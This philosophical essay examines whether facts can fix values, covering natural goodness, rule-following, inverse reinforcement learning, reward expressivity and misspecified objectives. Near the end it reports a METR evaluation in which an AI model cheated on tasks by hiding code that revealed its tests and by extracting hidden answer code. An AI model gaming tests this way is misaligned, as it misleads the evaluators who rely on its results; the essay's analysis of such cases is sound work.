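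She then writes a monograph on the "umbrella jelly", with sentences such as "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". Thompson calls such sentences *natural-historical judgements*. "The wolf hunts in packs" is another. They are not universal, since a wolf that hunts alone does not refute the claim about wolves. They are not statistical either. The monograph describes how the egg becomes a polyp and then an adult, but only a tiny fraction of eggs get that far. If many more did, the sea would be full of jellyfish within a few generations. The average number of tentacles also may not be 144.

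These judgements also combine in a way that statistical ones do not. Most people in a town may own a car, and most may be over forty, without most being car owners over forty. But if the bobcat has four legs and the bobcat breeds in spring, then the bobcat has four legs and breeds in spring. A sentence that combined the bobcat's whole natural history in this way would probably not describe any bobcat that ever lived.

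A natural history leads directly to evaluations. If the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles, then one with 143 is defective in that respect. Thompson says that general standards for a species just put its natural history "into an evaluative key".

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot added the restriction that lacking a feature is a defect only if the feature has a function. In her examples, given by Land (2019), a blue tit without the blue spot on its head is merely unusual, but a peacock without a brightly coloured tail is defective, because only the tail has a function. Land finds it unclear what Foot means by "function". Foot was interested in the part a feature plays in the present life of the species, which for plants and animals means staying alive and reproducing, and she did not mean a history of selection.

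Levy (2009) explains that these evaluations depend on the life of the species, not on how things turn out for one animal. A slow deer is defective even if one day it is a fast deer that gets caught in a trap. An animal can also be defective without being worse off for it. Foot's best-known example is a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. Another is a honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance to show other bees where it is.

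Foot held that human beings who act badly are defective in the same sense. According to *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, she thought moral goodness is a special case of natural goodness. People depend on trusting one another, much as wolves depend on hunting together, and someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him is like the wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt.

Nobody chose the standard for wolves, unlike the standards for chairs or tennis. Thompson makes a similar contrast with a bonsai that wins a prize although, as a Japanese black pine, it is badly deformed. The prize depends on what people like, but the deformity doesn't. A mosquito that cannot bite is defective, but a doctor trying to stop malaria might hope that every mosquito will be like that. So to call a mosquito or a wolf defective is to say that it falls short as a member of its kind, without saying that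 it would be better if it didn't. For animals, Foot's standard gives relative value that is independent of anyone's purposes.

### Cheats that natural selection favours

Evolutionary biology casts doubt on the idea that each species has a single way of life. Many male bluegill sunfish build nests and guard the eggs. Others mature early, stay small and, instead of building nests, dart into those of the larger males to fertilise eggs. A naturalist would say that the bluegill has two kinds of male, not that the small males are defective. It is then hard to see why wolves that hold back from the hunt could not be a second kind of wolf, if enough of them did well that way.

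Tim Lewens raised a general form of this problem in 2020, when he objected that it is unclear what makes one natural-historical judgement true and a competing one false. "The wolf joins the hunt" and "the wolf joins the hunt unless it can eat without doing so" might both fit every observation, yet a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective under the first judgement and normal under the second.

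Thompson's partial reply is that we cannot avoid such judgements even when we merely describe an animal. A naturalist may call certain parts of a jellyfish its reproductive organs even if that jellyfish never reproduces. She knows what they are only because she knows how the species reproduces. Even to say where the animal ends, she needs to know that its tentacles are not parasites. Thompson compares this to reporting what someone has said, which requires knowing what the words mean in the language she is speaking. So a sceptic who gave up natural histories would also have to give up many ordinary facts about living things.

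This is a good reply to someone who thinks natural history is just a set of value judgements we project onto animals. It does not answer Lewens, because we can identify a wolf's teeth and tell that it is eating without deciding whether the free rider is defective.

The problem is more serious for human beings. Hostility to strangers may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it may still help some groups. If it belongs in our natural history, then on Foot's view a person who is kind to strangers might be defective. If it does not, there must be some reason other than survival and reproduction for leaving it out. Scott Woodcock posed this as a dilemma for Foot: either her theory has morally objectionable results, or it relies on a standard that does not come from natural norms.

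Jordan accepts that Foot's standard is not based on what is empirically typical of human beings, but denies that this is a serious weakness. Foot never claimed that the standard summarised typical behaviour, so she can accept this without giving up her theory. However, it means that we could not learn what a good human being is like just from a complete record of what people have done and how their traits helped them survive.

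### A wolf that can reason

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires the ability to reason. It used to join the hunt by instinct, but now it can ask why it should. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it also sees that the others will catch the deer without its help and that it could still take a share. McDowell argues that "wolves need to cooperate" does not settle what this wolf should do. Similarly, a person can agree that human beings need honesty and still ask why she should be honest today.

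Foot replies that the wolf's question rests on too narrow a view of reasons, on which a creature has a reason to do something only if doing it serves what the creature wants. She thought that human beings reason well only if they also count a promise, or another person's need, as a reason in itself. Someone who sees no reason to keep an inconvenient promise is therefore reasoning badly, and if he asks for a further reason to reason well, there is none to give him.

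Thompson's idea of a life form helps to explain this reply. Some creatures could use reason only to work out how to get what they want, while for others it could also be natural to act on a promise. We have to know which kind a reasoning wolf is before we can say whether McDowell's wolf is reasoning badly. We seem to treat ourselves as the second kind, since we often call a choice unreasonable without asking what the person wanted.

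If Foot is right about human beings, the result is more than relative value. The promise-breaker cannot excuse himself by saying that he doesn't care about being a good human being, because not caring is part of what is wrong with him. Wittgenstein's critic made nearly the same point when he told the liar that he ought to want to behave better.

But a purely factual description probably can't give this result. People keep promises, and they also break them and take pride in it. Both habits are common, and both have helped people to survive. Thompson himself rejects the view that we know about the human form only by observing people from outside, as his naturalist knows about jellyfish. A naturalist from another planet could record every promise that anyone on Earth had ever kept or broken, and she would still have to decide how to finish the sentence that begins "The human being, having made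 a promise".

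## Inferring values from a record of behaviour

The naturalist who recorded every kept and broken promise might hope to learn human values from her record. She would first have to infer what people valued from what they did, for example whether a man repaid a loan because he had promised to or because he feared for his reputation. Then she would have to decide whether the things people value are worth valuing. Hume's Law applies only to the second step. What someone values is a further fact about him, which a complete description would include. A record of behaviour contains much less and may not be enough to determine what he values.

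### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a sceptical argument from Wittgenstein's later remarks on following a rule. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and somebody asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, because she may always have meant *quus* by it. The quus of two numbers is their ordinary sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise, so every sum she has done fits both rules.

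Even after someone has worked out 68 + 57, a sceptic can pick a rule that fits her answers so far but departs from addition at some larger number. Knowing how she would answer every possible sum would not settle which rule she means, because people are disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, her answers fit some odd rule perfectly, yet we would say that she means addition and sometimes gets it wrong. Someone who answers 5 to 68 + 57 could be adding badly or correctly following "quus", a rule that gives 5 for that sum.

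Addition is surely the simpler rule, but Kripke replied that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, which the sceptic denies. The sceptic claims that nothing in the woman's mind or behaviour makes it true that she meant plus. If he is right, it is hard to see how "the man meant to kill" could state a fact, and a complete description would lose most of its psychology. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. But even if there is a fact about which rule she follows, her past answers do not reveal it.

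On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's solution is that we may say someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, take a similar view of moral rules. Unlike a falling rock, which is also governed by rules, someone working out a tip can make a mistake, and other people judge whether she has. They doubt, however, that there is always an agreed community to judge whether someone has followed a moral rule properly.

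A record of behaviour can fit more than one set of values. A woman who has never told a lie may be following the rule "never lie" or the rule "never lie except to save a life". If she has never had the chance to save a life by lying, her record fits both rules.

### The last apple

According to the economic theory of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, someone who buys tea when she could have afforded coffee reveals that she prefers tea. Amartya Sen objected in a series of papers that we cannot infer preferences from choices in this way.

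In an example from 1993, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, though she would have taken one if there had been two. She likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. If her choices are described only as taking an apple or taking nothing, she seems to prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. An economist can remove the inconsistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there is another" as different options. But he needs to know about her manners to see that this is the right way to describe her choice. If he may divide up options however he likes, he can make any behaviour look consistent.

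Sen had also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes act from what he called commitment. One man might give to a campaign against the torture of strangers because hearing about it makes him ill. Another, acting from commitment, might give the same amount because he thinks torture is wrong, even though hearing about it doesn't make him feel worse off. If we infer from each gift that giving made the man better off in his own view, we may be right about the first and wrong about the second.

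### Three ways to play the same hand

People also make mistakes, so a choice may not serve any of the chooser's motives. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this problem is for inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer a person's *reward function* from her behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. In the paper, her *planner* is whatever turns those values into actions, including all her biases and errors.

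Suppose that Alice is playing poker and can either call or fold. She calls with a strong hand and folds with a weak one. At least three combinations of values and planner produce exactly this behaviour:

| Alice's planner | Strong hand: value of calling, folding | Weak hand: value of calling, folding |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: she does what she values more | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Anti-rational: she does what she values less | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
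| Indifferent: she calls with strong hands and folds with weak ones, whatever she values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Watching Alice for longer will not show which of the three combinations is correct, because they all predict the same action in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, since an indifferent planner would produce that behaviour whatever the rewards were. Even the rational Alice in the table is odd, because she values calling with strong hands for its own sake and doesn't care about money. This reading takes revealed preference to its limit by defining her values as whatever she does, so she can never make a mistake.

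In physics, this ambiguity may not matter much. If two theories make the same predictions, we can use either, as the online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. But someone who wants to help Alice has to know whether to help her win or lose. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, the helper's loss will be at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function compatible with Alice's behaviour.

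It is tempting to reject the anti-rational Alice as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue that this does not rule her out:

1. Any correct hypothesis about Alice's values and planner predicts her behaviour. So a program for the hypothesis needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour, and no correct hypothesis can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
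2. A programmer who has a description of the behaviour can write each row of the table with a short addition, such as "value whatever Alice does at 1 and everything else at 0". So all three rows are close to the simplest possible hypothesis.
3. It takes only two minus signs to reverse both the values and the planner. So whatever the true hypothesis is, its opposite is about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the true hypothesis is considerably more complicated than those in the table, because it has to specify how much of Alice's behaviour is error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe what wine is worth to one of these people, we would have to separate out the influence of the digits. Armstrong and Mindermann think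 this requires information that is not in the behaviour, and they cite evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational.

They offer this only as a conjecture. It could be false, because the shortest way to predict Alice might be to work out what she wants and how she reasons, just as the shortest way to predict the planets is to use the laws of motion. The true hypothesis would then be about as simple as the ones in the table, but its simplicity would still give us no reason to prefer it to them. Its opposite would also be equally simple.

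Alice's internal reasoning might reveal what she wants when her behaviour does not. In Armstrong and Mindermann's own version of the poker example, she has a full house, and Bob, who is betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. If Alice wants money, she may reason from the cards that she will probably win, and call. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and also call. We could tell which she wants if we could read the procedure she uses and knew what its parts stood for. So the result shows a limit on what we can learn from behaviour, but that limit might not apply to a complete description of Alice.

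Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's problem, with Alice's reward function in the place of "ought". This seems wrong if the reward function represents what she actually wants. It is a fact about her that she wants money, just as it is a fact that she called, and inferring it is like inferring a belief from behaviour. They do have a reason to call the extra assumptions we need "normative", since these include claims about what counts as roughly rational. If Alice's values are what she *would* want if she reasoned well, we cannot identify them without a standard of good reasoning, so we have to make an evaluation even before we ask whether her values are good.

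### Assuming that people are rational

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that assume people try to maximise their expected reward, with some unexplained variation in their choices. Even on this assumption, behaviour does not determine the rewards. Suppose someone chooses between two actions in each of ten situations. Her behaviour gives us only ten independent probabilities from which to infer twenty rewards, one for each action in each situation.

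Suppose a commuter always takes the shortest road to the station. She may care only about arriving, or she may also enjoy every turn that brings her closer and dislike, to the same degree, every turn that takes her further away. These extra likes and dislikes add up to the same total on every route to the station, so they never affect which one she takes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to rule out additions of this kind. But they can affect her choice if the roads change. If the left turn at the church no longer led to the station, a commuter who cared only about arriving would stop taking it, but one who enjoyed the turn itself might not.

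Researchers have found several assumptions that narrow down the answer:

- **Different environments.** If we can watch a rational person in two environments that differ enough in where her actions lead, we can recover her rewards up to a constant.
- **A known reward.** We can also recover them if we already know the reward for one action in every situation, as well as her beliefs and how much she discounts the future. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, researchers assumed that a reader who stopped got a reward of zero from then on. If such an assumption is false, the model can still fit every choice perfectly while getting the rewards wrong.
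- **Accurate beliefs.** Economists often assume that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the actual probabilities. Otherwise a choice that looks like an unusual preference might come from an ordinary mistake about the facts.
- **A known goal.** A study of professional tennis players assumed that servers wanted to win the game, and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances.

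These methods can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But these assumptions all presuppose that people are trying to get what they value, so none of them would rule out the anti-rational Alice if she were a real possibility.

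Other researchers have tried to assume less. Some build biases into their model of the planner, such as a tendency to give too much weight to the near future. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose way of choosing changes as they learn, and does not assume that they already choose nearly as well as they could. Researchers can also ask people to compare two courses of action, an approach that *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses alongside learning from observed conduct. Their answers provide more evidence, but answering is also behaviour, and people can answer carelessly or insincerely.

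The problem extends to beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an AI system's behaviour reveals its model of the world and, if several models fit that behaviour, which actions remain possible in new circumstances. In everyday life, we judge each other's values using shared assumptions about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. These assumptions give us good reason to trust our judgements, but they also mean that we don't draw those judgements from behaviour alone.

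### Copying what people do

Even if we knew what everybody valued, we would not know what they ought to value. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) uses this point to criticise attempts to give machines values by having them imitate people. If few people tell the truth, for example, it does not follow that it is ethical not to. The paper describes a robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to push people aside.

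One could add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this would allow a normative conclusion, but they think the premise is flawed. People cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also argue that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others.

The point about cheating shows why machines should not copy our *conduct*, but it is a weaker objection to the premise about our values, because someone who cheats on his taxes may still value honesty and feel ashamed. There is also a possible reply to the claim that people do not want each other's values. If people wish that they and others cared more about honesty, that wish is one of their values, and a machine that learned their values fully would learn it too. But some people have cruel values and no wish to change them, so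 anyone defending the premise still needs to specify whose values count.

Kim and colleagues prefer to start from moral principles and use observation to apply them. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants one and can get away with it. Applying one of their principles means checking whether he could still expect to get away with it if everyone with the same reasons did the same. He could not, because the shop would install better security. Evidence about people's behaviour can support this prediction, but the principle itself has to come from another source.

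### Millions of answers to a dilemma

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. According to Kim and colleagues, it has collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. One group of researchers used the responses to model how people decide. Another treated them as votes, giving each option points according to how people ranked it. Kim and colleagues note that concluding the winning option is right requires a further premise, that the option with the most points is the right one. They doubt this premise, pointing out that a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote.

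LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no set of dilemmas can serve as a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark combines a dataset with a measure of performance, so it needs answers to score against. But philosophers use dilemmas to bring out disagreements between moral theories, and between those theories and people's intuitions. In the best-known pair, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing a person off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would act in both cases, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push the person. Most people say they would act only in the first case. Marking the popular answers as correct would favour one side of the dispute that the dilemmas were designed to expose.

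LaCroix and Luccioni also object, less persuasively, that such benchmarks assume moral realism without defending it. Disagreement does not show that there is no correct answer, and a realist has good reason to reject the Moral Machine as a standard, because a majority can be wrong about moral facts as well as physical ones. The responses could serve as a standard if moral words simply described what most people approve of. Hume came closest to this position, but he wanted spectators to judge from a common point of view, and a website cannot check whether its visitors have done so.

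LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because it is then natural to ask whose values they are. A score could accurately measure how often a car's choices match those of survey respondents, and would be a descriptive statement about the car and those respondents.

### Whims and commitments

In *The Specification Trap*, first published in 2025, Spizzirri (2026) claims more generally that data about people's preferences cannot settle what ought to be done. He says that someone who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a whim or social conformity. She may also have misunderstood the options, or be trying to influence what an AI system does later. The choice looks the same in every case, and Spizzirri argues that more behavioural data could not resolve the ambiguity, because the ambiguity is between what she chose and what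 she ought to have chosen.

His examples do not support this. A whim and a commitment are different motives, and a complete description would record which one she had. Further behaviour is often good evidence of the motive too. A whim may pass by the next day, and someone who was only conforming may choose differently in private. His examples show obstacles to finding out what people value, as Sen's do.

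A better example is one where we know the motive. Suppose a man turns refugees away because he is deeply committed to keeping foreigners out. He understands the options and nobody is watching him. We know exactly why he turns them away, but we can still ask whether he should. Hume's Law supports Spizzirri here, since no description of the man's commitment logically entails that it is good.

Spizzirri also says that descriptive data cannot "fix" normative content. If supervenience is true, a complete description does fix normative content, but a record of behaviour may not, because the same record could describe both Anscombe's doctor and the poisoner.

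An obvious way to get from data to an "ought" is to add a normative premise. Suppose we accept that a host ought to serve her guests the food they prefer if it is no harder to serve. If we learn that a guest prefers fish to meat and that both are equally easy to serve, it follows that the host ought to serve him fish. The normative premise did not come from the data, but Hume's Law does not require it to.

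Spizzirri considers a similar reply, that we can assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details. He answers that this moves the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it. He objects to the assumption that each person has a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes on a single scale. He calls this a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice, and thinks it is false because, as Isaiah Berlin argued, values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale.

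Spizzirri is right that the framework needs a defence. But this does not show that preference data are useless for deciding what to do, because every moral argument rests on some moral premise. His answer works best against frameworks that assume a lot. Someone who agrees with Berlin can accept the premise about dinner guests, because it does not require ranking liberty against equality.

Spizzirri also argues that a system that leaves some options unranked must still choose between them when it acts. Its choice will depend on a hidden weighting, be arbitrary, or require a person to decide. This is a serious problem if we want one rule to settle every conflict between values, but less so if we only want to know what to cook or which of two equally safe roads a traveller would rather take.

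A premise that is safe at a dinner table may not be safe when generalised to "we ought to help people get what they want". The man who stabbed his guest wanted the guest dead and the debt forgotten. Even if we had inferred his wants perfectly, this premise would imply that we ought to have helped him kill the guest. We could limit it to wants that harm nobody, or to wants he would keep if he reasoned well. But we would then have to decide what counts as harm or as reasoning well, and we could not do that just from a longer record of what he wanted.

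## Objectives written as factual specifications

People who want something done usually state it as a rule, test or target rather than leave others to infer it from their behaviour. They often write it as a *factual specification*, so that facts alone determine whether someone has met it. For example, "the shortest road to Granchester" can replace "the right road". This makes the goal easier to check, but the specification usually leaves out why the goal was worth setting.

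A value missing from a specification may be only *unrepresented*, meaning that someone who knows the specification's purpose can still supply it. The value is *lost* if nobody can recover it from the specification, or if pursuing the specification destroys it. In 1974, the United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, mainly to save fuel during the oil crisis. An official who remembers the crisis can still supply that purpose, so for the official it is only unrepresented. A driver who has only the road sign can't tell whether the limit is meant to save fuel, prevent deaths or reduce noise, so the purpose is lost to the driver.

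### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, which nobody can settle by deduction from the rule alone.

Lon Fuller replied in the same year that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the rule was meant to keep out memorials.

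I think Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) gives the best account of this case, because it separates what a rule covers from the rule's purpose. For Schauer, a rule has a factual condition, such as "if something is a vehicle", and a consequence, such as "it may not enter the park". The condition is a generalisation about when the purpose is at stake. It covers too much if it applies to harmless things like the memorial, and too little if it misses harmful ones, such as a loudspeaker carried in by hand. On this view, the rule does forbid the truck, even though the result is bad.

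Hart later noted in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the people who made the rule wanted peace and quiet in the park, but may never have thought about a toy car with an electric motor. In that case, they had not decided how much quiet to give up for the children who enjoy such toys, and an official who knew everything about their purpose would still have to choose. So a value that the rule leaves unstated is not always fully settled in anyone's mind.

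### A thousand drives

A rule can cover too much and too little at once. Suppose people make 1,000 drives on a road with a speed limit intended for safety.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Over the limit | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The speed limit gives the wrong result for 70 drives, permitting 40 unsafe ones, perhaps in thick fog, and forbidding 30 safe ones, perhaps on an empty road. An official who knows the limit is meant to keep people safe can warn the driver in the fog and let off the driver on the empty road. As long as she applies the rule, safety still affects how it is enforced, even though the rule doesn't mention it.

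Schauer explains why she could do worse by ignoring the limit and asking only whether each drive was safe. If she misjudges one drive in ten, she will get 100 wrong, compared with 70 under the limit. Drivers would also find it harder to predict her decisions. But the limit has these advantages only if officials apply it in some cases where they believe it gives the wrong result. If they set it aside whenever they think its purpose requires this, they are just applying the purpose. So there can be good reason to deliberately leave a value out of a rule, and even to stop people from supplying it.

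### What a reward function can represent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It has no supervisor who knows what the reward is for, unless somebody provides one. The designer chooses a reward function, which usually assigns a number to each action in each situation, or *state*. Many researchers have assumed that any goal can be expressed as such a function.

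Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that this assumption is false for the usual kind of reward function, which is *Markov*. This means that the reward depends on the present state and action, and not on anything that happened earlier. They call a full set of instructions about what to do in each state a *policy*, and one way they define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. (They also consider a stricter version, in which all the acceptable policies must earn exactly the same.)

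In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. The state is just the robot's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward function makes these four better than all the others.

A smaller case helps show why. Suppose a cook is making two courses and has promised one guest a course with nuts and another guest a course without, so she must put nuts in exactly one. Somebody tries to express this requirement by giving each course points. The first course gets n₁ points if it contains nuts and p₁ if it is plain, and the second gets n₂ or p₂ in the same way.

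| First course | Second course | Acceptable? | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuts | plain | yes | n₁ + p₂ |
| plain | nuts | yes | p₁ + n₂ |
| nuts | nuts | no | n₁ + n₂ |
| plain | plain | no | p₁ + p₂ |

The two acceptable menus have a combined score of n₁ + n₂ + p₁ + p₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever the numbers are, the acceptable menus cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this case, with two states and two actions.

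*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later made this limit more exact. According to the paper, a set of policies can be exactly the best ones under some reward only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. For the robot, every square's list would have to include all four directions, which would also permit a zigzag. For the same reason, no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

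One way round the limit is to use several scores. The cook could keep a score for each guest, one counting the courses with nuts and the other counting the courses without, and require at least one point on each. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that, apart from degenerate cases, several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Another way is to put more into the description of the state. If it records whether the first course contained nuts, the points for the second course can depend on that. But a description that includes the whole history soon becomes too long to learn from, which is one reason Abel and colleagues give for studying Markov rewards.

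They also tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some tasks matched no reward function, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. A smaller share of tasks matched one as the acceptable policies became less alike. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any single function working in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a machine will operate may therefore be unable to write its reward, even if she knows exactly what she wants it to do.

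"Always move in the same direction" and "put nuts in exactly one course" are both purely descriptive tasks, so the theorem shows that one format for stating facts cannot express some other facts. These results do not support Hume's Law, because they give no reason to think that evaluative goals are harder to express than descriptive ones.

A reward function can also match a task perfectly without specifying the task's purpose. Suppose the cook's two scores work, but the guest who cannot eat nuts goes home ill before dinner. Someone who has only the scores will keep serving the plain course, while someone who knows about the promises will see that it no longer matters.

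### When pursuit destroys what the objective omits

How well a rule matches its purpose depends partly on whether people have aims besides complying with it. The speed limit gave the right result for 930 of 1,000 drives, but most drivers want to arrive alive as well as avoid a fine. Suppose a delivery company pays its drivers for each parcel and makes deductions only for speeding. They might keep within the limit while reading messages at the wheel and skipping their breaks. The number of unsafe drives within the limit could then rise far above 40, although neither the road nor the limit has changed.

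Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical model of this problem. It makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- A robot's objective mentions some of these attributes but not all of them.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as it can go, and nothing else about the person's values affects it.

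"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state under a robot's actions, every attribute that the robot's objective omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a school has ten hours a week for literature and spends *a* hours on exam practice and *b* hours on discussing books. The worth of the course is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. The school's funding depends only on *a*.

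| Hours of exam practice (a) | Hours of discussion (b) | Worth of the course (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, pursuing the measured goal improves the course, and an inspector who visited then would have evidence that the funding rule was working. By eight hours of practice the improvement is gone, and every further gain on the measure makes the course worse than it was at the start. The head teacher may know why discussion matters, but the course no longer includes any.

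In this example the worth can't fall below 3.16, because nobody can discuss books for less than zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about worse cases. If any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, then any fixed objective that omits it will eventually leave the person as badly off as we choose to specify. In their own example, the designers of a system that recommends posts to readers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. Total value rises for a while and then falls below its starting point, whichever two of the four the objective includes.

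The model's assumptions are strong. In a real school, exam practice might make pupils better at discussing books, so the two would not simply compete for hours. Unlike the robot, people also stop pursuing a target when they are tired or ashamed of what they are doing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the more familiar example of universities judging scientists by how many papers they publish. The universities get more papers, but scientists have an incentive to split one good piece of work into several thin ones. This is a loss, though far from the worst the model allows, presumably because most scientists still care about science.

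The model also doesn't show that objectives fail *because* they are factual, since all its attributes are measurable quantities, including the ones that the objective omits. If the school's funding depended on √a + √b, a purely factual objective would lead to the best course. A short list of facts fails because it is incomplete. If the facts fix value, a complete factual objective also exists in principle, but if evaluative words are shapeless, nobody may be able to write it. Heylighen argues more strongly that specifying a complete measure of value is impossible, because the factors that matter interact in too many ways for any computer to work through. That is good reason to expect any objective we write to leave something out. But people can sometimes state a general preference without listing the cases it covers, as in the school's formula.

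### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, met a problem of this kind when it tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) explains that the estimate depended heavily on how METR identified and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more such attempts than in any publicly available model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

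| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

All three estimates come from one record of what the model did. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not consider any of the three estimates robust. The middle estimate is so uncertain partly because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post because it drew on confidential information, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

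I think this shows only that the record of facts does not settle which question about a model we ought to care about. That is a narrower conclusion than that facts cannot settle how good the model is. We could ask how long the tasks are on which the model can get the checking program to report a success, or how long the tasks are that it can solve in the way we asked. Each question has a factual answer, although METR's data may not be good enough to give it. A company hiring the model to write software will care about the second question, while someone worried about break-ins might learn more from the attempts that METR counted as failures.

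The checking program shows how a test can leave out what its writers valued. They wanted working software, but the program checks only whether the submitted code passes. METR's staff can supply what the program leaves out as long as they read through the runs. If they published only the program's results, readers would see a horizon of more than 270 hours and could not tell from that number that anything was wrong.

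### Can facts define "cheating"?

METR counts a model as cheating if it gets a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using "disallowed" strategies, when it should have solved the task within the "expected" constraints. The definition avoids words like "dishonest", but it may still contain value judgements.

"Disallowed" is the easiest part to state factually. If the model was told not to open a certain folder, whether it opened the folder is a matter of fact. "Bug" is harder, because a bug is a departure from what the software is supposed to do. We can still treat this as a fact about the designers' intentions, just as it is a fact that Anscombe's shopper failed to buy what was on his list. "Expected" could mean what the designers predicted or what they required. Here it must mean what they required, since a brilliant solution that nobody predicted is not cheating.

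METR could define cheating as using a method that the designers meant to exclude. This definition would be factual, but cheating would then be bad only in Wittgenstein's relative sense.

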